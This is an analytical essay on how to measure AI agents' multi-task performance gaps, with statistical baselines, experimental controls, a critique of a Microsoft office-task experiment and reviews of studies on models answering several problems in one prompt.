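If an agent solves 80% of tasks both in isolation and in workloads of ten, and its successes are independent, it will complete all ten tasks in about 10.7% of workloads (0.8^10). A report could then accurately say that success fell from 80% on single tasks to 11% on workloads of ten, even though the multi-task gap, the isolated score minus the score on the same tasks together, is zero. A fair test for interference therefore compares the all-or-nothing score with 10.7%, not 80%.

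Even this figure rests on assumptions that can fail in either direction. The expected number of successes is the sum of the ten success rates whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the chance of a perfect run is the product of those rates only if the outcomes are independent. If one event, such as whether a shared server is up, decides all ten results, the agent completes either all ten tasks or none. With an average of eight successes, the chance of a perfect run is then 80%.

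Unequal tasks have the opposite effect. An agent that always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two also averages 80%, but it will never have a perfect run. Real agents lie between these cases. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The baseline for a perfect run should therefore be the product of the measured success rates on the individual tasks. Raising their average to the tenth power would set it too high.

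Dependencies change the expected count as well. Suppose that each of the ten tasks needs the result of the one before, and that the agent has an 80% chance at each task it can attempt. The expected number of successes is now

0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 3.6

That is less than half of the eight successes expected if the tasks were independent, although the agent is no worse at any single task. If the tester measured each task alone by supplying a correct version of the earlier result, the isolated score would be 80% and the workload score about 36%. None of the 44-point gap would come from interference in the sense of the agent confusing one task with another. The tester could remove the gap by supplying the correct earlier result in the workload too.

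A time limit can produce a similar gap. If each of the ten independent tasks takes 30 minutes, the agent needs 300 minutes to do them in series. With a limit of 150 minutes, it attempts only five and succeeds at four on average, which gives a score of 40% across all ten. Its success rate on the tasks it attempts is still 80%, so the limit accounts for the entire 40-point loss.

Whether a better agent could have avoided this loss depends on how the 30 minutes are spent. If the agent is active throughout and can do only one thing at a time, it can complete at most four tasks. But suppose each task takes 10 minutes of work followed by a 20-minute wait for a server that can run all the jobs at once. An agent that starts the next task during each wait will have started all ten jobs by minute 100, and the last will finish at minute 120. It could score 80% within the same limit. An agent that does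 nothing during each wait still scores 40%, and in that case the loss is due to poor scheduling. A benchmark should therefore report the best score possible within its time limit alongside the agent's score.

### The controls

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, distinguish tests that compare models, tests that compare complete agent systems, and tests of whether a fixed model or system holds up when its conditions change. Measuring a multi-task gap is the third kind of test, because the agent system stays the same and the condition that changes is the presence of other tasks. Any other difference between the two runs could explain the gap instead.

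A fair comparison requires the agent to do the same tasks both individually and as part of a multi-task workload. Using two different sets of tasks with similar average difficulty is not enough, because a few unusually hard tasks in one set could account for the difference in results. The instructions, starting files and tools should also match. If the harness supplies a task list only for the multi-task workload, the comparison will include the benefit of the list.

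Isolated tasks and workloads should also use the same verifier, including any feedback it gives. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, when an agent says it has finished, the harness checks its work and sends it back to continue if the check fails. If the agent got this help on isolated tasks but only a single check at the end of a workload, an agent that stops too early would do worse in the workload for that reason alone. Each task in the workload therefore needs its own check, with the same chance to continue after a failure.

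Comparable budgets are harder to define. A shared limit equal to the limit for one task is unfair, and it penalises some models more than others. Suppose a tester gave an agent two Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and three hours for both, and the agent spent 90 minutes on each. GPT-6 Astra would lose very little, since it reached the pass mark within an hour in 34 of its 36 successful runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro would lose more than half its successes, because its median successful run took 141 minutes. DeepSeek would then appear much worse than Astra at handling two tasks, even if neither model had difficulty with the second one.

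Adding up the individual limits is better, but it can favour the workload. Suppose five tasks take 10 minutes each and five take 50 minutes. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the agent can finish only the short ones, but with a pooled limit of 300 minutes, it can finish all ten. The workload score would be higher than the isolated score only because the agent could move unused time from the short tasks to the long ones. A tester can prevent this by keeping a separate limit for each task in both conditions, or by giving the isolated runs enough time that the limit rarely matters. Limits on steps or tokens need the same care as time limits, since models differ in how quickly they respond.

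Scaling the tool-call budget with the size of the task can also rule out a lack of calls as the reason agents stop early. In SkillHorizon, Liu and colleagues gave agents as many tool calls as the scripted solution used, plus half the number it used for business operations. In the largest tasks, 54.0% of the failed final answers came from agents that had completed less than a quarter of the local goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. In the smallest tasks, the figure was 2.4%.

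A fair comparison also has to account for the length of the history. An agent with ten tasks in one session has more text in its context window than an agent with one, and models can do worse with more text, whatever it contains. Running the same tasks in series removes the switching and matches the total length, but not the length at each stage. If tasks A and B have three stages each, the agent begins A3 with two earlier stages in its history in the order A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3, and with four in the order A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3. If it does worse on A3 in the second order, the cause could be the two switches back to A or the two extra stages of text.

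The tester can remove this difference by placing about two stages' worth of unrelated, finished work before A1 in the control run. The agent then reaches A3 with an equally long history but has worked on A without a break. The added material should resemble what it replaces, because random text is easier to ignore than a finished repair to a similar program and could make switching look more harmful than it is. The tester should also check whether the harness compacts or deletes history at the same point in both runs. Liu and colleagues' harness, for example, starts to summarise when the input reaches 200,000 tokens, and a workload may cross that threshold even if none of its tasks would alone.

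With these controls, a tester can divide the gap into parts. In an invented example, an agent scores 80% on isolated tasks, 76% on the same tasks after unrelated finished work of equal length, and 65% when it interleaves them. Of the 15-point gap, 4 points appear with the longer history and 11 with the interleaving. Those 11 points may still have several causes, such as confusion between the tasks or failure to return to one of them, and the tester would have to check the logs to find them. Each task should also appear equally often at the beginning, middle and end of the session, so that a hard task doesn't always come last.

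All of this requires repeated runs. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of ten independent tasks will complete six or fewer in about 12% of workloads by chance. If a tester runs the workload ten times and each isolated task ten times, each condition has 100 outcomes, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two success rates is about 11 percentage points. A real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With forty runs of each, the margin is about 5.5 points. It will often be wider in practice, because tasks in the same session can fail together, and ten failures with one cause provide less evidence than ten separate failures. Repeated runs are needed even in a fixed environment. Fan and colleagues ran each model through their simulated year five times, and four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some runs but not others.

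Finally, the tester should report counts as well as rates. An agent that completes 8 of 10 tasks has a success rate of 80%. If it completes 20 of 40, its rate drops to 50%, but its user has 12 more finished tasks. SkillHorizon found a similar pattern. The average number of completed goals rose between the smallest and largest tasks in six of the seven settings, while the share of required goals completed fell. A manager who wants as much work done as possible might accept the lower rate, but the 20 failures matter more if every unfinished task is a broken promise to a customer.

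The report should also state how many tasks the agent began. In the example with the 150-minute limit, the agent attempted five of its ten assigned tasks and completed four, so its success rate is 40% of assigned tasks or 80% of attempted tasks. Only the first rate includes the loss from lack of time. The second can also overstate the performance of an agent that chooses its own order, because the agent may begin with the easiest tasks and never reach the hard ones. The tester can correct for this by comparing the agent's results on the attempted tasks with the isolated scores for those same tasks.

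## The argument for a separate ability and the Microsoft experiment

Jaye and colleagues base their case for concurrent persistence on office work. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, a blog post about their paper, describes an employee who by mid-morning is dealing with a client report, a budget spreadsheet, a slide deck and a backlog of email, which all affect one another. Jaye and colleagues use the term "multi-horizon task environment" (MHTE) for a setting like this with at least 45 interleaved tasks.

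They argue that working on many unfinished tasks places demands on agents that a single task does not, and that tests with one task at a time don't place those demands on them. They conclude that agents fail under concurrent work in ways that such tests cannot show.

This conclusion needs the further premise that agents can't already meet the extra demands. An agent that keeps good notes while fixing one difficult bug may keep equally good notes on ten. Its single-task score would then still predict its results on a workload, even though single-task tests never include a second bug. The premise is a factual claim about agents, so supporting it requires an experiment.

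If concurrent persistence is a separate ability, some agents with similar scores on single tasks should differ in how well they handle many at once. Zhu and colleagues later found such a difference between two of the systems in AOS-Bench. If every agent lost the same share of its score when it had more tasks, a workload would only be a harder test of the same ability.

Before their experiment, Jaye and colleagues predicted four ways agents would fail: the context fills up, information from one task gets into another, dependencies become too complex, and the agent has to reprioritise too often. Each is plausible, but none follows from having many tasks alone.

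### A context that fills up

An agent with one task needs only that task's details in its context window. Jaye and colleagues reason that an agent with *N* active tasks needs the details of all *N*, so the text grows in proportion to *N* while the window stays the same size. If each task takes 20 steps and each step adds 1,500 tokens, one task adds 30,000 tokens, 12 tasks add 360,000, and 46 tasks add 1.38 million, which exceeds a one-million-token window.

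Much of this growth would occur without concurrency. A single task of 920 steps would also add 1.38 million tokens, and so would 46 tasks in series. But an agent working in series can forget the details of each task once it has finished, while an agent with 46 unfinished tasks will need details of every one of them again.

However, the agent can save those details in working files outside the window and keep only a note of perhaps 100 tokens for each task, recording where the files are, what stage the task has reached and what it is waiting for. Forty-six notes take up 4,600 tokens, and the agent can load a task's details when it resumes the task. The text in the window still grows with the number of tasks, but by 100 tokens per task instead of 30,000.

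Jaye and colleagues' own harness similarly stores plans and summaries outside the context window. A full context is therefore a problem of how an agent and its harness manage history, and better management can solve it if the notes contain the right details.

### Information from the wrong task

Jaye and colleagues call their next failure mode "memory interference". For example, an agent with two clients' budgets open might apply one client's discount to the other. The opportunities for such mistakes grow faster than the number of tasks, since 12 tasks form 66 pairs and 46 tasks form 1,035. But an agent is unlikely to confuse a database repair with a slide deck, so how similar the tasks are probably matters more than how many there are. Revising ten nearly identical contracts could cause more confusion than doing 46 unrelated jobs.

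There is also evidence of this failure mode outside the Microsoft study. Chang and colleagues observed agents that confused the requirements of different coding tasks, even though each task had its own copy of the code.

An agent can make this kind of mistake without interleaving tasks. The first client's discount stays in the conversation after the agent finishes that client's budget, and the agent can still apply it to the next client's. A test with tasks in series could therefore reveal interference too.

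### Dependencies between tasks

Jaye and colleagues describe the steps of a single task as a chain and the dependencies between tasks in an office as a directed acyclic graph, a network of prerequisites without loops. In this network, one task may wait for several others and hold up several more. The slide deck might need a total from the budget and a quotation from the client report, and the budget might need a price from an email. According to Microsoft, an agent must constantly check whether the earlier work is finished before continuing.

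A single project can have the same structure. A website, for example, can't open until its pages, payment form and legal notices are all ready. Single-task benchmarks can also test dependencies. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives an agent one desktop task at a time, with an average of 9.2 subgoals that depend on earlier ones. Because those subgoals form a sequence, the benchmark tests whether an agent can follow a long chain of dependencies, not whether it can manage a network of them.

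If each task's prerequisites are known, a short program can list the tasks that are ready to start. The agent's judgement matters when nobody has written the dependencies down, or when an earlier result changes after later work has used it. If the colleague corrects the sales figures the next day, the agent has to realise that the report it finished is now wrong.

### Deciding what to do next

Jaye and colleagues' last failure mode is "reprioritization overhead". An agent with one task can continue where it left off, whereas an agent with *N* tasks has to compare all *N* before each cycle of work. Suppose each task takes 20 cycles. With 12 tasks, the agent makes

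12 × 20 × 12 = 2,880

reviews of individual tasks, or 240 for every task in the workload. With 46 tasks, it makes

46 × 20 × 46 = 42,320

reviews, or 920 per task. The cost of each task has nearly quadrupled although the tasks themselves are no harder.

This calculation assumes that the agent reviews everything in every cycle, but it rarely needs to. Priorities change when a request arrives, a task finishes or gets stuck, or a deadline approaches. If all 46 tasks are available at the start and the agent reviews the remaining tasks only before starting each one, it makes 46 + 45 + … + 1 = 1,081 reviews.

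A crude rule may be enough for some workloads. When Zhu and colleagues limited GLM-5.3 to two tasks at a time, it came within four percentage points of the best policy in which the agent managed its own work. But their tasks had no deadlines and were all worth the same, so an agent couldn't lose much by choosing the wrong one.

### The experiment

Jaye and colleagues tested their predictions with 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Eleven of the tasks use Excel, nine use Word, seven use PowerPoint, and 19 involve more than one application. The researchers combined the instructions for all 46 tasks into a single prompt and gave it to an agent in one session. They did the same with samples of about 12, 23 and 35 tasks, stratified to keep different kinds of task in similar proportions.

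A session could last up to six hours and include up to 25,000 tool calls. A program scored each session by comparing the files the agent produced with reference versions, and an AI judge helped with complicated cases.

The researchers tested three agents that operate a computer through its screen. UFO2 is a Microsoft agent for Windows. CUP is named after computer-use-preview, an OpenAI model from March 2025. Hierarchical CUP is a layered version of CUP. Jaye and colleagues also list OpenAI's gpt-5.1 as the model for all their experiments.

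The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed. The numbers in brackets are the tasks completed, calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | About 12 tasks | About 23 tasks | About 35 tasks | 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% (1) | 8.7% (2) | 4.3% (1.5) | 4.3% (2) |
| CUP | 16.7% (2) | 13.0% (3) | 11.4% (4) | 8.7% (4) |
| Hierarchical CUP | 25.0% (3) | 17.4% (4) | 12.9% (4.5) | 14.1% (6.5) |

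The half tasks could come from partial credit, which *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for some tasks, or from averaging two runs.

Jaye and colleagues interpret the declines as confirming all four failure modes. Microsoft reports that completion fell from 16.7% to 8.7% "across all systems", but these are CUP's figures. The average for the three agents fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. The declines weren't steady, since UFO2 did slightly better with 23 tasks than with 12, and hierarchical CUP did slightly better with 46 than with 35.

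### Two tasks out of 12

Although the rates fell, the number of completed tasks mostly rose. CUP completed two tasks in the smallest session and four in the largest, so the 34 additional tasks added little to the total but didn't reduce it.

The decline in CUP's rate also depends on a single task. The agent completed two of the 12 tasks in the smallest session. If it had completed only one, its rate there would have been 8.3%, slightly below its 8.7% in the largest session. With so few tasks, two successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 48%.

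Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the one observed, assuming the load made no difference. The two-sided probability is about 0.59 for 2 of 12 against 4 of 46, about 0.51 for UFO2, and about 0.4 for hierarchical CUP, whose 6.5 tasks must first be rounded up or down. Differences of this size are common by chance alone.

The test treats the two sessions as separate samples, but the small session's tasks came from the same set of 46. A better analysis would count how many of the tasks that appeared in both sessions were completed in only one. The load table can't support this because it gives only totals. If the two tasks that CUP completed in the small session were among the four it completed in the large one, its performance on those two did not drop.

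The choice of tasks could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose an agent can always complete the same four of the 46 tasks and none of the others, whatever else is in the session. A random sample of 12 will contain at least two of those four about 28% of the time. In those cases, the agent would score 16.7% or more in the small session and 8.7% in the large one, even though the load has no effect on it.

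Agents also vary from run to run on identical tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that a configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Chance has a much larger effect in sessions with only 12 to 46 tasks. Computer-use agents can vary just as much. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model's best run scored 0.80, matching the best run by a Claude Opus model, but Qwen did not repeat that score in its other runs.

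Jaye and colleagues' own tables may contain an example of such variation. In one table, UFO2 was given each application's tasks in a single prompt, 7 to 19 at a time, and completed 5 of the 46. In another table, which also describes its sessions as limited to one application, UFO2 completed only 2 of the same 46. If the set-ups were the same, the agent's score more than halved between runs. However, the text around the second table describes one session with all the tasks. In that case, smaller sessions may have helped, although a difference of three tasks is too small to be sure.

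Errors in scoring matter more when so few tasks succeed. The researchers checked their judge against human labels on 11 finished tasks and found about 90% agreement, very likely 10 of the 11, when the judge inspected the output files. If the judge had decided every case, the same error rate could produce four or five wrong verdicts in a session with 46 tasks, which is as many tasks as CUP completed. The comparison with reference files presumably made the actual number lower.

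A low probability from the Fisher test would not have settled the question either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that compared single scores from two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. Researchers can address this problem by repeating the sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 16.7% to 8.7%, they would need about 270 task results at each load, assuming the results are independent, or around 23 sessions with 12 tasks and six sessions with 46.

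### The missing score for tasks alone

The experiment compares 12 tasks with 46 but never tests a task on its own, so it can't measure a multi-task gap. An agent might lose most of its ability as soon as it has a second task, or lose none until it has thirty. Both patterns would fit Jaye and colleagues' interest in concurrent work, but they would call for different remedies.

*UFO2* (2025), the paper that introduced Microsoft's agent, offers a rough substitute. Its test uses 49 tasks from the Windows version of OSWorld, 27 of them in single office applications. Jaye and colleagues' set also has 27 such tasks, so the two sets probably overlap almost completely. Each task ran independently, with a limit of 30 steps.

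OpenAI's Operator, an agent with a computer-use model, completed 14.3% of these tasks, which is below CUP's rate in the 12-task session and above its rate in the 46-task session. If Operator is a fair stand-in for CUP, this suggests either that CUP lost no ability in the 12-task session and some in the 46-task session, or that the small sample was easy.

UFO2 scored between 16.3% and 32.7% when given one task at a time, depending on the version of the agent and the model. In the Microsoft experiment, the agent completed 8.3% of its tasks when given 12 and 4.3% when given 46. Its score therefore seems to fall more between one task and 12 than between 12 and 46, which would support Jaye and colleagues' general claim better than their own comparison does. But the single-task runs used the older models GPT-4o and o1, and the full version of the agent had special commands for office applications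 and help documents tailored to the benchmark. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

Low scores on isolated tasks would also have hidden any interference, because an agent can't lose a task to distraction if it already fails that task alone. In the 2025 comparison, no agent completed more than two of the 22 tasks (9.1%) that spanned several applications. If the 19 such tasks in the Microsoft experiment were equally hard, interference could hardly have lowered scores on about 40% of the workload.

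The same experiment would be more informative with stronger agents. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, so it could complete most of the tasks in separate sessions, and a lower score in a shared session would be easy to see. Such an agent might also handle 46 short tasks in one session without difficulty, in which case the decline that Jaye and colleagues found would reflect the limits of weaker agents.

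### What the joined tasks demanded

Xie and colleagues wrote OSWorld's tasks as separate jobs. Each has its own starting state, which the tester sets up on a virtual machine, and its own script to check the result. Many instructions make sense only in that starting state. In a review of the Ubuntu version, Epoch AI quotes the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please", for which the tester opens a presentation in advance.

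When seven PowerPoint tasks share a session, the agent also has to work out which presentation an instruction refers to. Jaye and colleagues put the source files in a standard folder structure so that agents could find them. But finding the file is still an extra step that the original task may not require, and an agent with 46 tasks has more files to choose from than one with 12.

Jaye and colleagues write that the joined version adds concurrency, dependency tracking and reprioritisation to the original benchmark. But joining independent tasks doesn't make one depend on another, unless two of them use the same file or one leaves a program in a state that obstructs the next. The agents received all their instructions at the start, so no new request changed their priorities. They could also do the tasks one at a time.

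The tasks were also mostly short. An MHTE consists of tasks with 10 to 30 or more dependent actions each, but Epoch AI reports that most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions, with a median of six. People who tried the tasks for Xie and colleagues took a median of 112 seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the tasks in the first version as "mostly short and narrow". Spreadsheet tasks and tasks with several applications take more steps than average, so the tasks Microsoft selected may be longer than these figures suggest. Even so, they are closer to a long list of short tasks than to dozens of long projects, and only the session with all 46 tasks reaches the 45 that the definition requires.

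The loads also differ in the time available per task. The six-hour limit allows 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks, but less than eight minutes with 46. Jaye and colleagues describe the largest sessions as lasting several hours, so it is unclear whether any reached the limit. If some did, part of the decline comes from lack of time. The limit on tool calls is less of a concern, since 25,000 calls allow more than 500 for each of 46 tasks.

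All four proposed failure modes predict a lower completion rate at a higher load, and so do a shortage of time and a harder selection of tasks. A completion rate can't tell them apart. A researcher could instead look in the logs for the different traces they would leave:

- If the context is too full, failures should become more common after the harness has compacted the history, and reloading the lost details should prevent them.
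- If the agent confuses tasks, names, values or instructions from one task should turn up in the files of another.
- If dependencies are the problem, the agent should begin tasks before their prerequisites are ready, or fail to update them when a prerequisite changes.
- If reprioritising costs too much, the agent should spend a growing share of its steps or tokens on choosing between tasks.

In failed runs, Jaye and colleagues saw contexts overflow despite summaries, actions drift away from the agent's goals, and early failures spread to later tasks. These observations suggest possible causes of the decline, but without counts of each problem at each load, they can't show which problem became more common as the number of tasks rose, or how much of the decline it caused.

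### The same trend in three agents

Jaye and colleagues defend their interpretation by pointing out that all three agents did worse with 46 tasks than with 12. A fault in one agent's design can't explain that, and three declines are more convincing than one. But if each agent were equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all three would still do worse one time in eight.

The three results are also less independent than this calculation assumes. The agents worked on the same tasks, so an unusually easy small sample could raise all their scores at the lowest load. CUP and hierarchical CUP also share a model, so they are likely to succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Together, the three agents completed 6 of 36 tasks at the lowest load and 12.5 of 138 at the highest. A Fisher test on these totals, which ignores the dependence between agents, still gives a probability of about 0.2.

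The results with Microsoft's own harness are better evidence against task selection as the explanation. With the harness, UFO2 and CUP had about the same completion rates at 46 tasks as at 12. If the larger set were simply harder, those rates should have fallen too. But the harness added only 1.5 to 3.5 completed tasks per agent in the largest session, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

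Nothing in the table suggests that handling many tasks is separate from general competence, either. Hierarchical CUP did best at every load, followed by CUP and then UFO2, so the ranking at 12 tasks was enough to predict the ranking at 46. Three agents are too few to rule out a separate ability, but evidence for one would have to include agents whose ranking changes as the load rises.

The study found that three agents completed at most a quarter of the office tasks they received in one session, and that their observed completion rates were lower with 46 tasks than with 12. It proposed that the extra load caused this decline, that four mechanisms were responsible, and that these mechanisms amount to a failure of a separate ability. A researcher could test the first proposal with the existing benchmark by running each of the 46 tasks alone, with the same agents, starting folders and limits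 per task, and then repeating the joined sessions often enough to compare the results task by task.

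## Shared context without switching between unfinished tasks

The Microsoft experiment did not score any of its tasks alone. Other researchers have scored tasks both alone and together in simpler settings, where a model answers several questions in one reply or finishes each task before it receives the next. The model never has to put a task aside and return to it, so these studies show how much accuracy it loses just because tasks share a prompt or a session. An agent that interleaves its tasks also shares context between them, so shared context may explain part of its multi-task gap.

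### Problems the model had already solved

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller et al., 2026) tested each model on problems it had solved in three out of three attempts when given one problem at a time. Each new prompt contained 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these problems, with their wording unchanged, and the model had to answer them in order. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten at a time. The seven open models in the study also lost accuracy, especially three small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

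A model can pass the filter on a problem it doesn't always solve. If it succeeds 80% of the time, it has about an even chance of three successes in a row (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and it will still fail about one in five later attempts. Li and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the isolated score on new attempts, not the three used for selection. They also graded each answer separately, so the 7 points don't come from requiring ten right answers at once.

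The models did not run out of tokens either. A response to ten GPQA-Diamond problems averaged 8,900 tokens, about 8% of the limit. Around 2% of the responses on this set contained answers that the grader could not read. That is too few to explain the overall losses, although the rate reached 20% for one model.

The loss would be smaller for a user whose problems include some the model usually fails, because accuracy on those is already low. Across all the GPQA-Diamond problems, including those it had failed, Opus 5 scored 89.5% with one problem per prompt and 88.7% with six. Most models improved on two sets of easy questions. When they answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA six at a time, their average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, possibly because they overthink such questions when given them one by one.

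### Less reasoning for each problem

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. To find out how much of it each problem received, Li and colleagues labelled the problems Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the model to name the label whenever it turned to a problem. If *T*(*k*) is the number of thinking tokens that a problem gets in a prompt with *k* problems, the results roughly follow a power law:

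*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *kᵐ*

Across the open models and question sets, the median exponent *m* was −0.54. With ten problems, each one gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, because 10^(−0.54) ≈ 0.29. For example, 10,000 tokens would fall to about 2,900.

An exponent of 0 would mean that the other problems made no difference, and an exponent of −1 would mean that the model divided a fixed amount of reasoning among all the problems. The median exponent is about halfway between. In the example, the model writes 29,000 tokens for ten such problems, nearly three times what it writes for one but far below the 100,000 it would write if it solved them separately.

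The exponent varies widely. For Qwen3.8 27B the median was −0.15, which means that with ten problems in a prompt, each gets 71% of the reasoning it would get alone. Opus 5 has no fitted exponent, but its output per problem fell by only 18% with six problems per prompt, while an exponent of −0.54 implies a 62% cut in reasoning. The 29% figure therefore describes mostly small open models and may well overstate the effect in the strongest ones.

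Models shorten their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every problem, but they fail first on problems that need long reasoning. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy problem that it could solve with 200, and 10,000 on a hard one that needs at least 6,000. In a prompt with ten problems, it uses 290 and 2,900. It still solves the easy problem, but it uses less than half the tokens it needs for the hard one.

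To test whether shorter reasoning alone can cause such failures, Li and colleagues gave models one problem at a time and cut off their thinking at the length it had reached in the shared prompt. Accuracy fell, again most on the problems with the longest reasoning. The drop was larger than in the shared prompt, as one would expect when a model has to stop mid-argument instead of planning a shorter solution. Cutting reasoning short is therefore enough to cause losses of this size, although the experiment can't show that it causes all of them. Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the last, which had gone through reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy.

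Each model failed on much the same problems when the group size changed, with a correlation of 0.81 between the losses. Between different models the correlation was only 0.24, so a tester can't use one list of fragile problems for every model. By placing each model's own fragile problems in smaller groups and the rest in larger ones, Li and colleagues saved 43% of the tokens on average without losing accuracy.

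Most of the models also reasoned less about problems near the end of the prompt and lost more accuracy on them, though Qwen3.8 27B did not. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes a similar pattern when several questions share one explicit budget. Models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented, used less and less of the budget on later ones, and adjusted little for how many points each was worth. If agents treat a list of jobs the same way, an important job could get too little attention because the user mentioned it last.

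### Equal alone, unequal together

A year earlier, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) had found the effect on hard problems in *REST*. They gave 34 reasoning models several questions per prompt, rotating the questions so that each appeared once in every position. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.7% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, when given one problem at a time, and averaged 52.5% when given two to five together. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 96.2% both ways.

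Models that score about the same on single questions can also differ sharply when given several at once. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored 93.0% and 94.6% on the mathematics set MATH500 when given one problem at a time. With several problems per prompt, they scored 66.8% and 89.0%. The wider gap need not reflect a separate ability to handle several problems, because a test on which both models score over 90% can hide a difference in mathematical ability. On the harder AIME24 problems, given one at a time, the larger model led by 72.9% to 54.2%.

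A comparison of two smaller models is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B beat L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max on single AIME24 problems, 29.2% to 20.0%, but lost when the models were given several at once, 5.0% to 15.1%. A difference in general strength can't easily explain this reversal. L1 had been trained to limit the length of its reasoning, and Pan and colleagues found that models with such training usually kept more of their accuracy on several problems at once. Single-question scores can therefore rank models wrongly for work on several questions. But answering a handful of short problems in one reply is very different from keeping track of a two-hour data job.

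### More items or more text

Every added problem also makes the prompt longer. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of problems from the effect of prompt length. They used very simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and kept only items that every model in the comparison had classified correctly when given one at a time. They then gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive reviews. Accuracy declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and then fell sharply. With 1,000 or more items, no model's success rate exceeded 40%.

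To vary length alone, they added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates barely changed. In a further analysis, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with text length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

These results show that the number of items matters more than the length of the text here, but they don't prove that a model handles each item worse when there are more of them. The combined answer usually has to be exact, so one mistake can make it wrong. A model that classified each item correctly with a constant probability of 99.9% would get all of them right in 95% of runs with 50 items, 82% with 200, 37% with 1,000 and 14% with 2,000. This decline resembles the reported collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each review stays constant.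 Adding filler to each review would not change these percentages either.

A second version of the test, in which the models also listed their answer for each item, gives better evidence. At a constant error rate of 0.1%, a model would make about two mistakes in 2,000 items. In runs with mistakes, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash an average of 5.5. At least some of the models therefore lost accuracy on the individual items, to very different degrees.

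### From one reply to one conversation

Irrelevant text does more harm when the problems are hard. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 Olympiad-level math problems under four conditions: alone, together with a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or as the second message in a chat that began with a request to solve a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

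| Model | Alone | Two problems in one message | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

On average, the models lost 13.5 points when they had to answer two problems at once, 5.7 after the Shakespeare and 3.2 after an earlier problem. The smallest loss came in the last condition, which is the closest to tasks in series. On GPQA-Diamond the losses were closer together, at 6.2, 5.8 and 4.4 points respectively. Results from crowded prompts therefore can't be applied directly to agents that receive one task at a time.

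A short chat can still change how much a model reasons. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% less reasoning on the average GPQA-Diamond question when the question was the second message in a chat than when it was asked alone, yet the model's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. The questions evidently needed much less reasoning than the model gave them when they were asked alone.

Irrelevant context mostly reduces the checking a model does after it reaches an answer. In Qwen3-32B, a long irrelevant passage shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly complete solutions and had the model continue each one, with and without irrelevant text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the text and 21% without it. The partial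 solutions were the same in both conditions, so the irrelevant text itself must have made the model more likely to stop.

Making the model check its work again recovered only part of the lost accuracy. An inserted instruction to recheck everything raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the Olympiad problems from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the context, and to 71.8% with it removed. The irrelevant text seems to make checks less effective as well as less frequent.

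Desktop agents also did better when they received their tasks one at a time. In the chains of two to four OSWorld tasks that Siu and colleagues built, GPT 5.5 completed 49% of individual tasks when one prompt listed the whole chain and 63% when each task appeared only after the previous one. Opus 4.7 improved more, from 32% to 50%. But part of the difference could come from the scoring. When tasks arrived one at a time, the tester checked each result immediately and so missed any damage from later tasks, but it checked whole chains only at the end. The comparison also uses only one run per chain and has no scores for the same tasks run in isolation.

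Siu and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely completed an entire chain, and the best result was 31%. This low rate is not evidence of interference between tasks, because an agent that completes each task independently with a probability of 63% would finish about 27% of chains if the three chain lengths were equally common.

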